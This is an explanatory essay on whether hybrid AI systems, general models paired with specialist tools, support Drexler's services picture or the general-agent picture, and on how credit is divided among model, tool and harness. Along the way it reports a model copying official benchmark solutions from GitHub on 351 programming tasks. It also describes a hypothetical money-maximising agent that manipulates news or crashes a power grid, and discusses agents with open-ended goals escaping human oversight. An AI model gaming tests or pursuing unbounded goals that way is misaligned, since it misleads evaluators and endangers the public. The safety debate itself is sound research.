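# Hybrid AI systems that pair general models with specialist tools: do they support the services picture or the general-agent picture?

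## What are hybrid systems, and what do the two pictures say about them?

A hybrid AI system combines a general model with at least one specialist tool and depends on both for its results. The general model is usually a large language model, trained on broad data and usable for many unrelated tasks. The specialist tool is a program or trained model built for one kind of task, such as playing chess or predicting a protein's shape. Some of the strongest results in AI have come from such pairings, and they bear on a dispute about what general machine intelligence will look like. Eric Drexler (2019) set out the services picture, which he called comprehensive AI services (CAIS), in *Reframing Superintelligence*. In this picture, general ability can come from many bounded services working together, and agents are an optional product. In the older and more familiar general-agent picture, general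 ability comes mainly from single broadly capable systems that pursue goals over long periods.

A chatbot with a code interpreter is a simple hybrid system. Suppose a user asks it how many times the thirteenth of a month fell on a Friday between January 2009 and December 2015. A language model produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next, which is a poor way to count. On its own, the model might estimate that one month in seven qualifies and divide 84 months by seven to get 12. With the interpreter, it can instead write a few lines of Python that check the weekday of the thirteenth in each of the 84 months and count the Fridays. The interpreter runs the code and returns the correct answer, 14, which the model reads as text and puts into a sentence. The interpreter does all the counting, but it could not have processed the English question itself.

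The model's request to the interpreter is a tool call, which is output in an agreed format that the surrounding software, called the harness, treats as an instruction to run another program. The harness runs the program and adds the result to the model's input. It also manages the model's memory and its retries when something fails.

A code interpreter executes whatever program it receives, so it is the least specialised of the specialist tools. A chess engine takes a position and finds a strong move by searching a very large number of continuations and scoring the positions they lead to. A solver takes a problem in exact form, such as a set of equations or the constraints on a timetable, and looks for values that satisfy it. A proof assistant, of which Lean is the best known, checks every step of a proof written in a formal language and rejects the proof if any step fails. A formal prover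 is a separate system that searches for proofs, which the proof assistant can then check. Most of these programs are extremely reliable but work only on problems in their own format.

### Three ways of joining the parts

Engineers join general models to specialist tools in three main ways, which differ in what acts as the controller, the part of the system that decides what happens next.

In the Friday example, the general model is the controller. It chose to write a program and stopped after one run. It could have run a second program to check the first, or called a different tool. Chat assistants that search the web or run code generally work this way.

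A specialist system can also be in control and use a general model for one job. Theorem proving is the clearest case. A formal prover needs its problem in a language such as Lean, while mathematicians write in a mixture of prose and symbols. A general model can do the translating, which is called autoformalization. The specialist system then searches for a proof, and the proof assistant accepts or rejects each attempt. The general model has no part in deciding where to search or when to give up.

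In the remaining arrangement, a fixed program runs the general model inside a search. The program prompts the model for a candidate, such as code for packing boxes into a lorry, and an automatic scorer measures how well it does. The program discards the weak candidates, includes the best ones in its next prompt, and repeats this thousands of times. A person wrote the loop before the run began, and nothing the model produces can change it. The model contributes informed guesses, most of which can be bad because the scorer identifies the good ones.

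Real systems mix these arrangements. For example, a general model acting as controller may launch a fixed search that calls another copy of the same model. It is therefore often more accurate to ask what controls a particular decision than to classify a whole product as one type.

Drexler described arrangements similar to all three in a survey of how neural networks might be combined with conventional symbolic and algorithmic software. He cited networks that help a theorem prover choose which known facts to try, an example of a specialist system using a learned component for one job. He also described searches for better network designs in which a learned or evolutionary method proposes candidates and ordinary software builds and tests them, much like the fixed loop. He presented the arrangement with the model in control as a forecast (section 37.8.3). He expected neural systems to come to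 use the best conventional tools as people do, running code for physical models, image rendering or symbolic mathematics, through interfaces that would at worst resemble those people already use.

The forecast was right, including about the interface, since a language model that writes Python uses the interpreter much as a programmer does. But most of the networks in the survey were trained for a single task, so a 2016 system that chose premises for a prover combined two specialists and was not a hybrid in the sense used here. Tool use also fits either picture, since a single general agent would probably use a calculator too.

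### The services picture

In January 2019, the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford published the roughly 200-page report that contains this forecast. Drexler had been circulating much of it online as a series of documents since late 2016. He proposed studying how developers produce AI systems and what tasks those systems perform, while leaving open whether anything in this picture resembles a mind. He was arguing against a habit, in writing about superintelligence, of imagining a mind-like agent that chooses its actions to maximise some measure of how good the future is.

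His basic unit is the AI service, a system that delivers "bounded results with bounded resources in bounded times". His favourite example is language translation, where the job ends once the text is translated. A superhuman translator might need to know a great deal of history, psychology and chemistry, but it would use this knowledge only to translate. The bound applies to the task, and the system's knowledge can be as broad as the task requires. This matters for hybrids because a general model with encyclopaedic knowledge can deliver a service in the full sense, and answering the question about Fridays was one such service.

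Drexler argued that general intelligence requires an open-ended ability to develop new capabilities, which a collection of services does not automatically have. Learning to program changes a person, but a software system can build another system that has a new capability without changing itself. Generality can therefore lie in a pool of services that produces further services. Some interpret what a client wants and suggest designs, while others build and test the result, monitor it in use, and upgrade it. When no existing service covers a task, the pool makes one that does. Drexler held that a well-integrated and extensible pool of this kind would already be general artificial intelligence, differing from the usual idea mainly in not assuming that generality needs a single agent.

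In Section 38 of the report, "Broadly-capable systems coordinate narrower systems", Drexler argued from the division of labour that we should expect development to go this way. Today's superhuman abilities belong to organisations. For example, a company of specialists can design and build an airliner, which no individual can do. Drexler traced this advantage to the structure of knowledge. Organic chemistry and financial management depend on each other very little, so different people can learn them in parallel, and chemists and accountants need little contact in their daily work. The same should hold for machines. Packing all of that knowledge into one opaque system would only reproduce the divisions inside it, where they are harder to see.

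His evidence from machine learning was a translation system that Shazeer and colleagues described in 2017. It had thousands of small networks, called experts, and a component that chose a few of them to process each fragment of a sentence. The experts all had the same design, but during training they came to specialise in odd, narrow aspects of text. This arrangement allowed a thousandfold increase in the model's capacity.

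This case supports less than Drexler concluded from it. The manager and the experts were parts of one system, and nobody had decided what the specialties should be. Someone who believes in general agents can accept that labour divides usefully inside a trained network. The services picture also requires the divisions to fall between components that people can specify, test and replace. In the same section, Drexler wrote that it was difficult to imagine what "single-system generalization" across the whole range of human knowledge could mean. Models trained on broad text have since made its meaning fairly plain. Matthew Barnett's main criticism in *Updating Drexler's CAIS model* (2023) was that Drexler had neglected such models. In *"Reframing Superintelligence" + LLMs + 4 years* (2023), Drexler granted that they had diverged far from anything he anticipated but judged that his abstract model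 still fitted the facts quite well.

A pool of services also needs a way of sending each task to the right place, and section 39 of the report offers a mechanism. Deep learning systems commonly represent a thing (an image, a sentence, a product) as a long list of numbers, a vector, in such a way that similar things receive vectors pointing in similar directions. The usual measure of similarity between two vectors q and k is the cosine of the angle between them:

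similarity(q, k) = (q · k) / (‖q‖ ‖k‖)

The numerator multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds up the products, and the denominator divides out the vectors' lengths. Two vectors that point the same way score 1. In many dimensions, two vectors with random directions almost always score close to 0, so a clearly higher score is informative. Drexler suggested training representations of tasks and services together, so that a new task would be placed near the services able to perform it. Finding the nearest services takes little compute. He cited an algorithm that picks out a hundred near neighbours from more than ten million vectors within milliseconds on one processor, and the retailer Alibaba was already using it to match billions of customers and products.

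He pictured each service as a tile covering a region of this space of tasks, with broader services as larger tiles. Gaps between tiles stand for services that nobody has developed yet. Slower and more expensive services act as a backstop for these gaps, because they can train or design something new on demand. On this view, no single tile has to be very large, because what matters is the total area the tiles cover.

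In present-day hybrids, the general model usually does the matching by reading descriptions of the available tools and calling the one that seems to fit. Drexler assigned this coordination to a lookup among many components, whereas here the broadest component does it. A defender of the services picture can answer that coordinating is itself a service, and Drexler's report does say that some services exist to aggregate and coordinate others. A sceptic will see the beginnings of a general agent that happens to have some tools.

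Later papers also describe generality as a product of combination, mostly with agents as the parts. *Distributional AGI Safety* (2025) proposes a "patchwork AGI" hypothesis, in which general capability emerges from a network of agents with complementary skills. This depends on communication between the agents, so common standards for interaction may matter as much as any agent's skills. If deploying agents stays expensive, the network stays sparse and general capability comes later. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) cites Drexler for the idea that superintelligence might emerge from markets of AI services and tools, but it starts with generally intelligent agents, which Drexler thought unnecessary. *Position: Agentic AI System Is a Foreseeable Pathway to AGI* (2026) argues for composed systems over one ever larger model, starting with simple task routing and moving on to more complex networks of components.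 It supports this with mathematical derivations but concedes that no concrete theoretical proof yet shows composed systems to be superior overall.

### The general-agent picture

The most useful statement of the general-agent picture here is a reply to Drexler by Richard Ngo, an AI safety researcher. Ngo had read most of Drexler's report and discussed it with him over several months. In *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services* (Ngo 2019), he accepted much of Drexler's description. He expected AI services to replace people at most cognitively difficult jobs well before anyone built a single system superhuman at nearly everything. For example, a machine trained on court documents might imitate lawyers well enough to replace most of them without understanding law as they do.

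He doubted that this would remain a complete account as the technology grew stronger. He argued that powerful services are individually hard to make safe, while weak services are hard to combine into something that can compete with a unified agent.

His argument started from evolution. Humans are the only known example of general intelligence, and they are individual agents who pursue open-ended goals. They acquired their abilities, as a species and in each lifetime, through fairly unconstrained interaction with the world. If progress in AI also comes largely from semi-random search with a lot of computing power, and less from principled design, we should expect it to produce similar agents. This inference is weaker than it may look because it rests on one case and assumes that the process behind that case resembles AI research in the ways that matter.

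Ngo also argued, without relying on that analogy, that many complex tasks do not break into separable pieces. His example was the essay he was writing. To criticise Drexler's ideas, he had to keep in mind an overall impression of them, which came from conversations and reading, drew on wide background knowledge, and shifted as he wrote. It is unclear how one would divide that work between a service for understanding ideas and a service for writing essays, or what the two would pass to each other.

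He thought it uncompetitive to require that people specify each module's role and the connections between modules, or even be able to understand them, because learned structures were already beating human designs on fairly simple tasks. But the requirement cannot simply be dropped, because without it "service" would lose its meaning, and each lobe of the brain would count as one. He did not object to modularity itself, and said a general intelligence might well have modules. He added that people use much the same mental faculties for most of what they do. If many services need the same faculties, merging them into one system becomes efficient, especially if that system can pick up new tasks quickly without retraining.

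Running a company is a task with a long horizon. Suppose a firm starts with separate services that advise on strategy and carry it out, under a human chief executive. Once the executive can no longer improve on the advice or the execution, it is more efficient to remove the executive. The services then merge into one system that makes decisions and acts on them, perhaps with a goal as open-ended as maximising shareholder value. Ngo reported that Drexler agreed this would be dangerous. *Automating supervision of AI delegates* argues that a machine able to run a company would have to act on its own over long periods, and that it seems inaccurate to call something a tool when its nominal users may know very little about what it is doing.

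Even if every module stayed bounded, an overseer would have to combine them for unfamiliar tasks. Ngo thought this overseer would need a broad understanding of the world, superhuman planning, and training episodes of arbitrary length so that it could carry out and monitor complex plans. Training on small translation jobs naturally happens in short episodes with a definite end, but it is much less clear how to keep the overseer short-sighted.

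Finally, he argued that any lead for services would be temporary. He expected that researchers would at some point be able to build unified agents that optimise without bounds, and that these would overtake a system of services because they would have a more efficient internal structure and work harder at improving themselves. If modular systems are expected to come first, their present success is not strong evidence against the prediction that unified agents will win later.

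### Shah's replies, and the crux

Rohin Shah, another AI safety researcher, who had written his own summary of the report, answered Ngo point by point. He was sympathetic to the report but not fully convinced. Like Ngo, he thought deep learning had shown that training one system end to end eventually beats a structured design. He expected services to come first on any given task, and well-integrated systems to replace them gradually as computing power and data allowed.

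Shah thought the development of earlier technologies was stronger evidence than the single case of evolution. Engineers build new capabilities through research and development, piece by piece, for particular purposes. Ngo replied that no past technology had looked like a distributed system able to do every human task, so the history of technology gave no evidence on the exact point in dispute. Shah conceded that each of them was picking the comparison class that suited him, and that evolution deserved some weight. Neither had a way to settle the question, and it is hard to see how one could without watching what developers build.

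Ngo had also suggested that researchers would lean towards agents because people naturally think in terms of individuals with goals. Shah considered this argument weak. The researchers he knew, including those who trained agents by trial and error, thought about their systems far more concretely, and plenty of past AI work was not based on agents, such as the expert systems that encoded specialists' knowledge as rules.

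Shah and Ngo argued longest about the example of a chief executive. Shah expected people to keep making the strategic decisions for a long time, much as a driver using a navigation app nearly always follows the route but still checks that it doesn't lead onto a closed road. He did not think this had to slow decisions much, since the machine would do most of the thinking. Ngo answered that the human would then be acting as a board of directors, with the machine as chief executive. Shah replied that people do have significant control over chief executives, at least compared with the control they would have over a superintelligence bent on a long-term goal. By then the disagreement had narrowed to how much freedom of action a system can have and still count as a service, which no example of a hybrid system could settle.

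Shah pointed out that an overseer could have broad understanding and still be a service, as a translation system can. He agreed that an overseer with long-term goals would be dangerous, but said it could instead consist of bounded services, each handling part of the coordination. Whether this would work as well as a unified planner was, in his view, an empirical question. Ngo had anticipated this reply and said that the real disagreement would then be over how competitive such a decomposition could be. Shah agreed that decomposability was the crux.

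The word covers two separate conditions. The task must split into parts, and people must be able to specify the split without the result performing much worse than a system that learned its own internal divisions. Ngo objected mostly to the second. Hybrids are informative about it because the boundary between a general model and a specialist tool is about as explicit as a boundary can be. A person can read what crosses it, such as a chess position in standard notation, a Python program, or a theorem stated in Lean. But hybrids are a biased sample. Specialist tools exist mainly where somebody had already found an exact way to state the problem, so success in chess or algebra is weak evidence about essays and companies, where the difficulty Ngo described begins.

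Drexler offered his services model as both a description and a recommendation. He argued that it describes how developers already build AI applications, that this pattern can scale to superintelligent abilities, and that developers should stick to it because it helps with safety. He thought it fortunate that the two went together, since people more readily adopt a safety strategy that fits where the industry is already heading. But if commercial pressure pushed developers towards unified agents, the description would be wrong and the recommendation would become more urgent. Ngo, who doubted the forecast, valued the model most as a research agenda.

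Evidence from hybrids bears mainly on the services picture's description, the claim that broad ability arises from bounded components under some form of coordination. Its recommendation rests largely on claims about safety, which need a different kind of evidence. Even the description is hard to test, because the term "service" can cover so much. Drexler himself called the model extraordinarily flexible, and Ngo worried that it had replaced a fuzzy notion of general intelligence with an equally fuzzy notion of a service. An image classifier is plainly a service, but if a system that plans a company's ten-year strategy also counts as one, hardly anything a developer could build would contradict the picture.

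## What result would count for one picture and against the other?

We should expect tool use under both pictures, so a general model that calls specialist tools is no evidence for either. A person who uses a calculator is still a general agent. Drexler expected each complex service to use a range of narrower services to do its own job, and a translation service does not become an agent by looking up a technical term in a chemistry database.

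Probability theory gives an exact way to say this. Let E be some observation, S the services picture and G the general-agent picture. The strength of E as evidence between them is the likelihood ratio:

P(E | S) / P(E | G)

The likelihood ratio for a piece of evidence E is the probability of seeing E if the services picture is right, divided by its probability if the general-agent picture is right. Multiplying the earlier odds in favor of the services picture by this ratio gives the updated odds. Suppose someone puts the chance of widespread tool use at 95% on the services picture and 90% on the general-agent picture. The ratio is about 1.06, which would move someone from even odds to about 51% for services. These percentages are invented, but any plausible pair would be about as close together.

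A result helps decide between the two pictures only if it is likely under one and unlikely under the other. Five features of hybrid systems come closer to meeting this test than tool use does.

| Test | Expected on the services picture | Expected on the general-agent picture |
|---|---|---|
| Controller | A person, a fixed program or a general model with a limited remit decides what happens next | A general model chooses the goals, the steps and the stopping point |
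| Breadth | Unrelated fields rely on substantially different systems | One general component does most of the work in many unrelated fields |
| Persistence | Specialists keep their place as general models improve | General models take over the specialists' tasks one after another |
| Removal and swaps | Performance collapses without the specialist and survives a change of general model | Performance collapses without the general model and survives a cruder tool |
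| Bounds | Each task has a definite end and a limited budget | Systems pursue goals from one task to the next, with no fixed end |

### How to read the five tests

In most hybrids, a general model makes some of the decisions, so the controller test depends on which ones. Drexler thought that markets and battlefields could push people to hand tactical control to machines, because reaction time is an advantage there. He expected people to keep the strategic decisions, because the stakes are higher, speed matters less, and people can evaluate a machine's advice before acting on it. A general model that picks the next tool during an hour of programming is therefore consistent with his view, but one that decided which products a company makes, with nobody able to overrule it, would count against it.

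The same issue arises at the scale of an economy. A commenter on *Updating Drexler's CAIS model* asked who would do the business development, meaning who would decide where to apply AI. If the AI does it, the economy moves towards central planning by a machine, and the commenter saw no difference between that and a single sovereign AI. If the AI company does it, the company must be enormous to cover ten thousand uses, or must leave most of the work to its AI. If every business sets up its own tools, the arrangement looks much more like Drexler's. But the commenter doubted that this arrangement would stay free of agents, since in 2023 people were already trying to make GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, act autonomously.

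The breadth test is clearer, since anyone can count the fields a component serves. Drexler also made concrete claims about breadth in 2019. He wrote that for AI systems of the day generality was "a challenge, not a default". He thought it implausible that training a single system by trial and error would be the best way to get both witty conversation and skilful driving, and he expected translation, theorem proving, aircraft design and computer security to run on substantially distinct systems. But breadth is weak evidence of agency. A spreadsheet program serves accountants and biologists and has no goals. If one general model turns out to serve every field, that counts against a claim in the services picture but doesn't support the general-agent picture's claim that AI systems will pursue goals.

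The persistence test takes years to run. Ngo and Shah both expected services to come first, so a hybrid's lead over an unaided general model this year does little to decide between the two pictures. It is more informative to track the gap between the two systems on the same task over several generations of general models. Research benchmarks can distort this gap. Drexler thought researchers had good reason to work on relatively pure neural networks, even if hybrids came to dominate applications, because that work reveals the networks' limits. He expected engineers to combine networks with conventional software more and more as the technology moved from research into products. If he was right, benchmarks of unaided models will understate how many specialist tools remain in use. Whether neural networks need such symbolic software in principle is a separate dispute, which belongs with the evidence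 on code interpreters and solvers.

The crudest test is to remove one part of the system. Many hybrids fail completely when either part is removed, and that result favours neither picture. Swapping parts is more informative. One can replace a strong chess engine with a weak one, then replace the general model with a smaller one, and compare the losses. Even a clear result needs careful interpretation, since a part may be easy to swap only because several firms sell close equivalents. If three companies offer comparable general models, a developer can change supplier with little loss, even though the system could not run without a model of that kind.

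The word "service" covers a wide range of systems, which matters for the bounds test. Sotala (2020), in a short definition of the term, counted episodic reinforcement-learning agents as services. Reinforcement learning trains a system by trial, error and reward, and "episodic" means that each attempt has a definite end, with no reward carried past it. So a program that has learned to act on its own, and does so, can still be a service if its task ends. A long task can also be bounded, as when a model works for three weeks on a fixed budget and then hands over a finished design.

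Drexler gave a good example of a system that would count against the services picture. He imagined a reinforcement-learning system that could read from and write to the internet, with the objective of maximising the flow of money into certain accounts. It might manipulate the news or crash a power grid to raise the value of a financial bet, a scenario he called unpleasantly realistic. He also wrote that services are tasks performed for a client, and that it is better to speak of a system's goals when its actions serve no outside client. This system does have a client, the owner of the accounts, but its task has no natural stopping point. It is a service under his description of services as tasks done for a client, but not under his description of them as tasks with bounds. Bounds are the better criterion, since nearly any agent that a company builds will have an owner.

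### What Drexler conceded in 2023

Large language models became prominent after the 2019 report and were an early test of its expectations. In 2023, Drexler reviewed the report section by section and wrote that he had envisioned specialised systems providing specialised services, while language models showed that a single general technology could provide many different ones. On the breadth test, that result counts against his earlier expectation.

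Drexler did not think the generality of language models did much harm to the services picture. Developers adapt a general model to a task by training it further on material from one field or by writing a prompt that sets the context. The adapted model performs better, costs less and behaves more reliably, so a general model can fill a focused role, such as checking contracts. Drexler held that generality makes specialisation easier. He also observed that practical applications were combining language models with other tools and models, which fitted his claim that broad systems coordinate narrower ones.

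The concessions were about agents. In 2019 Drexler had argued that general agents would offer no compelling value, since a pool of services could do everything useful they could. In 2023 he still thought the world looked like one of AI services, but he said that language models might make general agentic systems more directly accessible than he had believed. Their development now seemed likely to him, even though services had reduced their value. He also worried that a language model, having learned to imitate many kinds of people, could readily act like a dangerous agent, even if an ideal reasoner in its position would have no reason to.

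Drexler's complexity argument also became weaker. In 2019, he argued that a general agent must do everything that a comprehensive set of services does, including the research needed to develop new abilities. He said that putting all of this inside one autonomous system does not make it simpler, and that calling the system an "agent" only hides the complexity. A single system would therefore be harder to build, with no clear benefit. But developers then obtained a very broad range of abilities in one system by training it on text, without first designing a component for each ability. In his reassessment, Drexler said this undercut his argument "significantly (but not decisively)", which seems fair. The argument now has little force against a single system having broad abilities, but it still has some force for open-ended self-improvement and the independent pursuit of goals, because training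 on text does not obviously supply either.

He concluded that what he called the abstract conceptual model still fitted reality quite well. More specific claims had done worse. For instance, he noted that stable patterns of delegation matched current developments more closely than the flat pool of services he had described in 2019, in which tasks were looked up by similarity. He was assessing his own theory, though he volunteered the concessions.

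He also thought the leading language systems would very likely use several models, even for tasks that are mainly about language. The most versatile services would interpret what people want, coordinate other models, and become functionally equivalent to well-behaved general agents. If so, the controller test would be weaker in the most interesting cases, because an observer would see a general model in charge on either picture. The two pictures would still differ on whether people could inspect and replace the parts underneath that model, and whether people gave the model its task.

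### Barnett's cost argument

Matthew Barnett complained that the 2019 report left out foundation models, which are large general models that developers train once and then adapt to many uses. In *Updating Drexler's CAIS model*, he described the future the report had suggested to him, while allowing that Drexler may not have intended it. Developers would train a new model from scratch for each task in the economy, using as little computing power as the task required. Automation would spread slowly from the tasks that were cheapest to automate to the most expensive ones. He thought this might have made sense in 2018, when most training budgets were tiny, but that it becomes very wasteful when training a model to perform adequately takes around 10^25 arithmetic operations.

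He illustrated the waste with invented prices. Suppose it costs $1 trillion to automate any one task from scratch. Alternatively, a developer can spend $999 billion on a general model and then $1 billion to adapt it to each task. For n tasks, the two totals are:

separate systems: n × $1 trillion

one general model, adapted: $999 billion + n × $1 billion

For a single task, a separate system and the general model each cost $1 trillion, so a developer would have no reason to prefer either. For ten tasks, separate systems cost $10 trillion, while the general model costs $999 billion plus $10 billion, or $1.009 trillion. For a thousand tasks, separate systems cost $1,000 trillion and the general model costs just under $2 trillion. Once the general model exists, each further task costs $1 billion, a thousandth of what a separate system would cost.

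In Barnett's example, the economy goes quickly from automating almost nothing to being able to automate almost anything, because nearly all the cost comes before the first task is automated. He did not claim that reality would be this abrupt, since generality increases smoothly as models grow. He guessed that it would take 10^5 to 10^10 times as much training compute to go from models that can barely automate a few valuable tasks to models that can automate nearly everything people do. He also concluded that only a few firms could afford to supply the underlying models, and that most important AI systems would be derived from a handful of them.

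The example explains why one component should turn up in many unrelated fields, and AI development has gone that way. It has no bearing on whether that component pursues goals, chooses its own tasks or ever stops working. Barnett presented it as an update to Drexler's model and thought the model's core might be right. When a commenter pointed out that Drexler's report had explicitly allowed services to have broad knowledge of the world, Barnett replied that his point was about costs, which a general model spreads over many tasks.

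The same arithmetic also leaves room for specialists if costs are compared task by task, whereas Barnett gave every task the same price. Suppose a strong chess engine costs $1 million to develop, while training a general model to play equally well costs $1 billion. A sensible developer would keep the engine and teach the general model to call it, creating a hybrid system. Specialists should therefore last longest on tasks that already have a cheap, exact method, and disappear soonest where building one means relearning much of what a general model already knows.

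Another reason Barnett gave for specialisation is that a general model costs more per use. He expected developers to adapt a model to a task and then compress it as far as they could while keeping its quality acceptable. Translation might need only a small model, while a machine acting as chief executive might need every ability it could get. A specialist made this way is an awkward case for the persistence test. It does a specialised job, which fits the services picture, but it comes from a general model, whereas the 2019 report led readers like Barnett to expect specialists to be developed separately.

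### Can any result count against the services picture?

Drexler's 2019 report gives good support to the objection that the services picture can absorb every outcome. He wrote that no bright line separates safe services from unsafe agents, and that the "C" in CAIS, for "comprehensive", is effectively equivalent to the "G" in AGI, artificial general intelligence. On this reading, anyone who proposes that a general agent could do something services could not has either misunderstood the model or rejected it. His list of possible services even includes building dangerous agents. According to one section title, the model is compatible with both strong and weak centralisation, and a commenter on Barnett's post recalled Drexler saying that he could easily imagine the whole ecosystem of services existing on one floor of DeepMind's building.

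Some of the forecasts also contain a small hedge. Drexler wrote that services of different kinds "will or readily could" run on substantially distinct systems. If they don't, "will" is false, but "readily could" may still be true, since developers might have been able to build distinct systems and chosen not to. Observing what developers build can hardly refute this weaker claim about what is possible.

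An argument in the comments under *Updating Drexler's CAIS model* shows the effect of this looseness. Barnett had credited Drexler with predicting millions of AIs rather than one huge system that acts as a unified entity. A commenter replied that GPT-4 was already closer to a unified system, since its copies had the same memories and largely the same values, with no factions among them. The commenter added that a few laboratories with a few big models had replaced the modular world Drexler depicted, and that stories about a single powerful agent had always allowed for many copies, so long as the copies acted together. Barnett answered that GPT-4 did not plot or coordinate with other instances of itself to achieve long-term goals, and was "just a bounded service". The commenter said that it was sold as a service for business reasons, and accused Barnett of a motte-and-bailey, making a bold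 claim and retreating to a modest one when challenged.

Neither of them was wrong about the facts. GPT-4's breadth counted against the services picture and its bounds counted for it, and the term "unified entity" was loose enough that each could pick the feature he preferred. The commenter suggested making forecasts and checking them two years later, and Barnett agreed that this might be worthwhile. He also agreed with another participant that forecasters should be judged against rival forecasters, not by a list of hits and misses. He added that people rarely make predictions clear enough to score, and that the comparison would be much easier if Drexler had made some.

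The objection succeeds against the widest version of the services picture, which counts anything useful a machine does for somebody as a service. No result could count against that version, so the success of hybrids doesn't support it. The narrower claims can fail. The expectation of substantially distinct systems for each kind of work has already largely failed, if one drops the escape clause. The report also suggested that high-level services would arrive before general agents. That ordering would be wrong if a broadly capable agent moved from one kind of work to another and pursued goals over months while bounded systems still covered only a small part of the same work.

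Other outcomes would be just as damaging to the services picture. General models might match their own hybrids without the specialist tools, across many fields and at a similar cost. Firms that gave a general model open-ended goals and the authority to act on them might consistently outcompete firms that kept each job bounded. Or engineers might find that dividing a complex task into parts that people can specify always reduces performance substantially, however well they draw the boundaries. This last result would confirm Ngo's central objection, however much the systems used tools.

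The general-agent picture is also hard to refute. The claim that unified agents will win eventually has no date, so its defenders can dismiss any current success of modular systems as a passing phase. The picture allows a general agent to contain modules or consist of many copies. A testable version would have to specify a period and a margin, for example that within five years no specialist tool except a plain code interpreter will improve the best general models by more than a few percentage points on professional work.

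Several results would count against the general-agent picture. Specialist tools might keep their lead through several generations of general models, even on tasks where developers had strong reasons to replace them. Fixed programs that call a general model for suggestions might do as well on long projects as general models that run the projects themselves. Developers might replace the general model with a much smaller one and lose little performance, which would suggest that the tools and the surrounding program supplied most of the ability. And companies that could use open-ended agents might keep buying bounded work, with people choosing the goals, without falling behind their competitors.

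The five tests measure different things, so their results could be mixed. Under the patchwork hypothesis, general ability emerges from a network of cooperating agents, so goal-pursuing systems would work within a division of labour. In the opposite mixture, a single general model would serve nearly every field, call specialists where they are cheap, and work only on bounded tasks that people set. That would contradict both Drexler's 2019 expectation about separate systems and the expectation that broad ability brings long-term goals.

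## How can credit be divided between the model, the tool and the software around them?

The final score of a hybrid system does not show which part was responsible for it. When a general model with a solver attached solves a problem, the model may have understood the problem, or the solver might have found the answer anyway, and the software around them may have mattered more than either. Researchers separate these explanations by removing or replacing a part, or by giving competing systems equal budgets.

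### Removing and replacing parts

An ablation removes one component, leaves the rest unchanged, and measures how far performance falls. Wang, Zhao and Ding (2026), in *MedicalHarness*, built a small harness with three switches and tested it on 107 medical tasks, such as calculating risk scores from patient records or resolving a refused insurance claim across several websites. One switch controlled whether the harness had the model summarise the older part of a run's history when the history grew too long for the model's input. Another controlled whether the harness showed the model a plan at every turn. The third controlled whether the model saw all its tools at once or had to search for a tool before using it.

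The researchers turned off the software's components one at a time for two models. On the browser tasks, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B succeeded 44% of the time with every component on. Without summaries it succeeded about 5% of the time, because the history exceeded the input limit in 67 of 72 runs. Removing the plan made no difference to Qwen's success rate, but it cut GPT-OSS-120B's from 18% to almost zero, because that model's median run shrank from 176.5 turns to 63.

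The value of summarising also depended on the test conditions. Five widely used harnesses summarised in only 2 to 5% of runs at their normal input limits. Wang and colleagues therefore lowered the limit to 65,536 tokens (a token is a word or part of a word) so that summarising happened often enough to study. At the normal limits, the same ablation would probably have shown a small loss, and a reader might have concluded that summaries barely matter.

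An ablation, which removes a part and measures the change in performance, also doesn't show what the part contributed. In *SWE-Bench Pro V2*, Dan, Da and colleagues (2026) revised a popular set of programming tasks drawn from real software projects. While preparing it, they found that a leading model had copied the official solution from the code-hosting site GitHub on 351 of the tasks it solved. When they blocked GitHub, the model solved only 237 of those tasks. Someone measuring the value of web access this way would have credited it with the other 114 tasks, although it had only supplied the answers.

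A component swap replaces one part of the system with a different or simpler version. Dan and colleagues ran three general models in three harnesses on all 642 of their revised tasks. The simplest harness, mini-swe-agent, gives the model only a command line and stops any command that runs longer than 30 seconds. The other two, Pi and OpenCode, add structured tools for reading, searching and editing files. Across the three harnesses, GLM-5.3 solved 95.6% to 96.6% of the tasks and Kimi K3 solved 96.0% to 97.7%. Inkling, the weakest of the three models, solved 91.6% with OpenCode and 84.1% with Pi.

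Swapping a part can show only that it is interchangeable with the alternatives tested, which may be close equivalents. The parts also affect one another. *Inside the Scaffold* (2026), a survey of the source code of programming agents ("scaffold" is another word for harness), gives the example of finding the right file to edit. When a person steers the agent, they usually find the file themselves, but when the model steers, it needs good search software. Swapping the search software would therefore give different results in the two designs.

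### Matching the cost

A hybrid usually uses more computation than its parts do alone, so some of its lead may come from that difference. Evaluators can control for this by letting the general model attempt each problem repeatedly until it has used as much computation as the hybrid.

*Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025) similarly compared whole systems. It tested nine models on nine benchmarks covering programming, web browsing, scientific work and customer service, in 21,730 runs that cost about $40,000. For each benchmark, it plotted a frontier showing the highest accuracy available at each level of spending. Straight lines joined neighbouring systems on the frontier, because a user can send, say, 30% of tasks to one system and the rest to another and get a result in between. On this reasoning, a hybrid justifies its cost only if it lies above its rivals'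 frontier. The most expensive run reached the frontier on only one of the nine benchmarks.

The conclusion can depend on whether cost is measured in dollars or tokens. Claude Opus 4.1 was on the frontier for one of eight benchmarks when Kapoor and colleagues counted dollars, and for three when they counted tokens. Dollar prices also change quickly. OpenAI had cut the price of o3 by 80% since its release, which would shift any dollar comparison that included o3 even though the model had not improved.

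In programming, too, harnesses differ most in cost. Vats and Golev (2026), in *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents*, found a fortyfold difference in token cost between harnesses, while the share of tasks solved varied by at most 8 percentage points. The pattern was the same with two different models. Dan and colleagues found that Kimi K3 used 1.3 million tokens per solved task in Pi and 2.6 million in mini-swe-agent. A tight budget could therefore reveal a large gap between two harnesses that look equal on a generous one. Running costs also leave out the cost of building a tool. A chess engine is cheap to run partly because programmers spent decades improving it.

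### Synergy and the Shapley value

A hybrid has synergy if it does better than its best single part:

synergy = score of the hybrid − score of the best part alone

*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) applied this measure to teams of people and AI systems, pooling 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. On average the teams did worse than the better partner working alone, so the average synergy was negative. The teams did usually beat people working alone, a weaker achievement called augmentation (Design Meets AI, *The Human-AI Collaboration Paradox*). According to MIT Sloan, combinations were most promising on tasks that people do better than the AI, and on creating content.

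These experiments involved human partners and mostly older AI, so they do not predict how well a model will work with a solver. They show, however, that adding a competent partner can lower a score. A general model can overrule a correct answer from its tool, much as a doctor can overrule a correct diagnosis from a machine.

Synergy gives one number for the whole pair. To divide the credit between the parts, one can use the Shapley value, which the economist Lloyd Shapley devised for sharing out the gains of a coalition. It averages what each part adds over every order in which the parts could join. A model and a solver can join in only two orders. Writing v for the number of problems that a combination solves, with v(nothing) = 0, the shares are:

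model's share = ½ [v(model) + v(both) − v(solver)]

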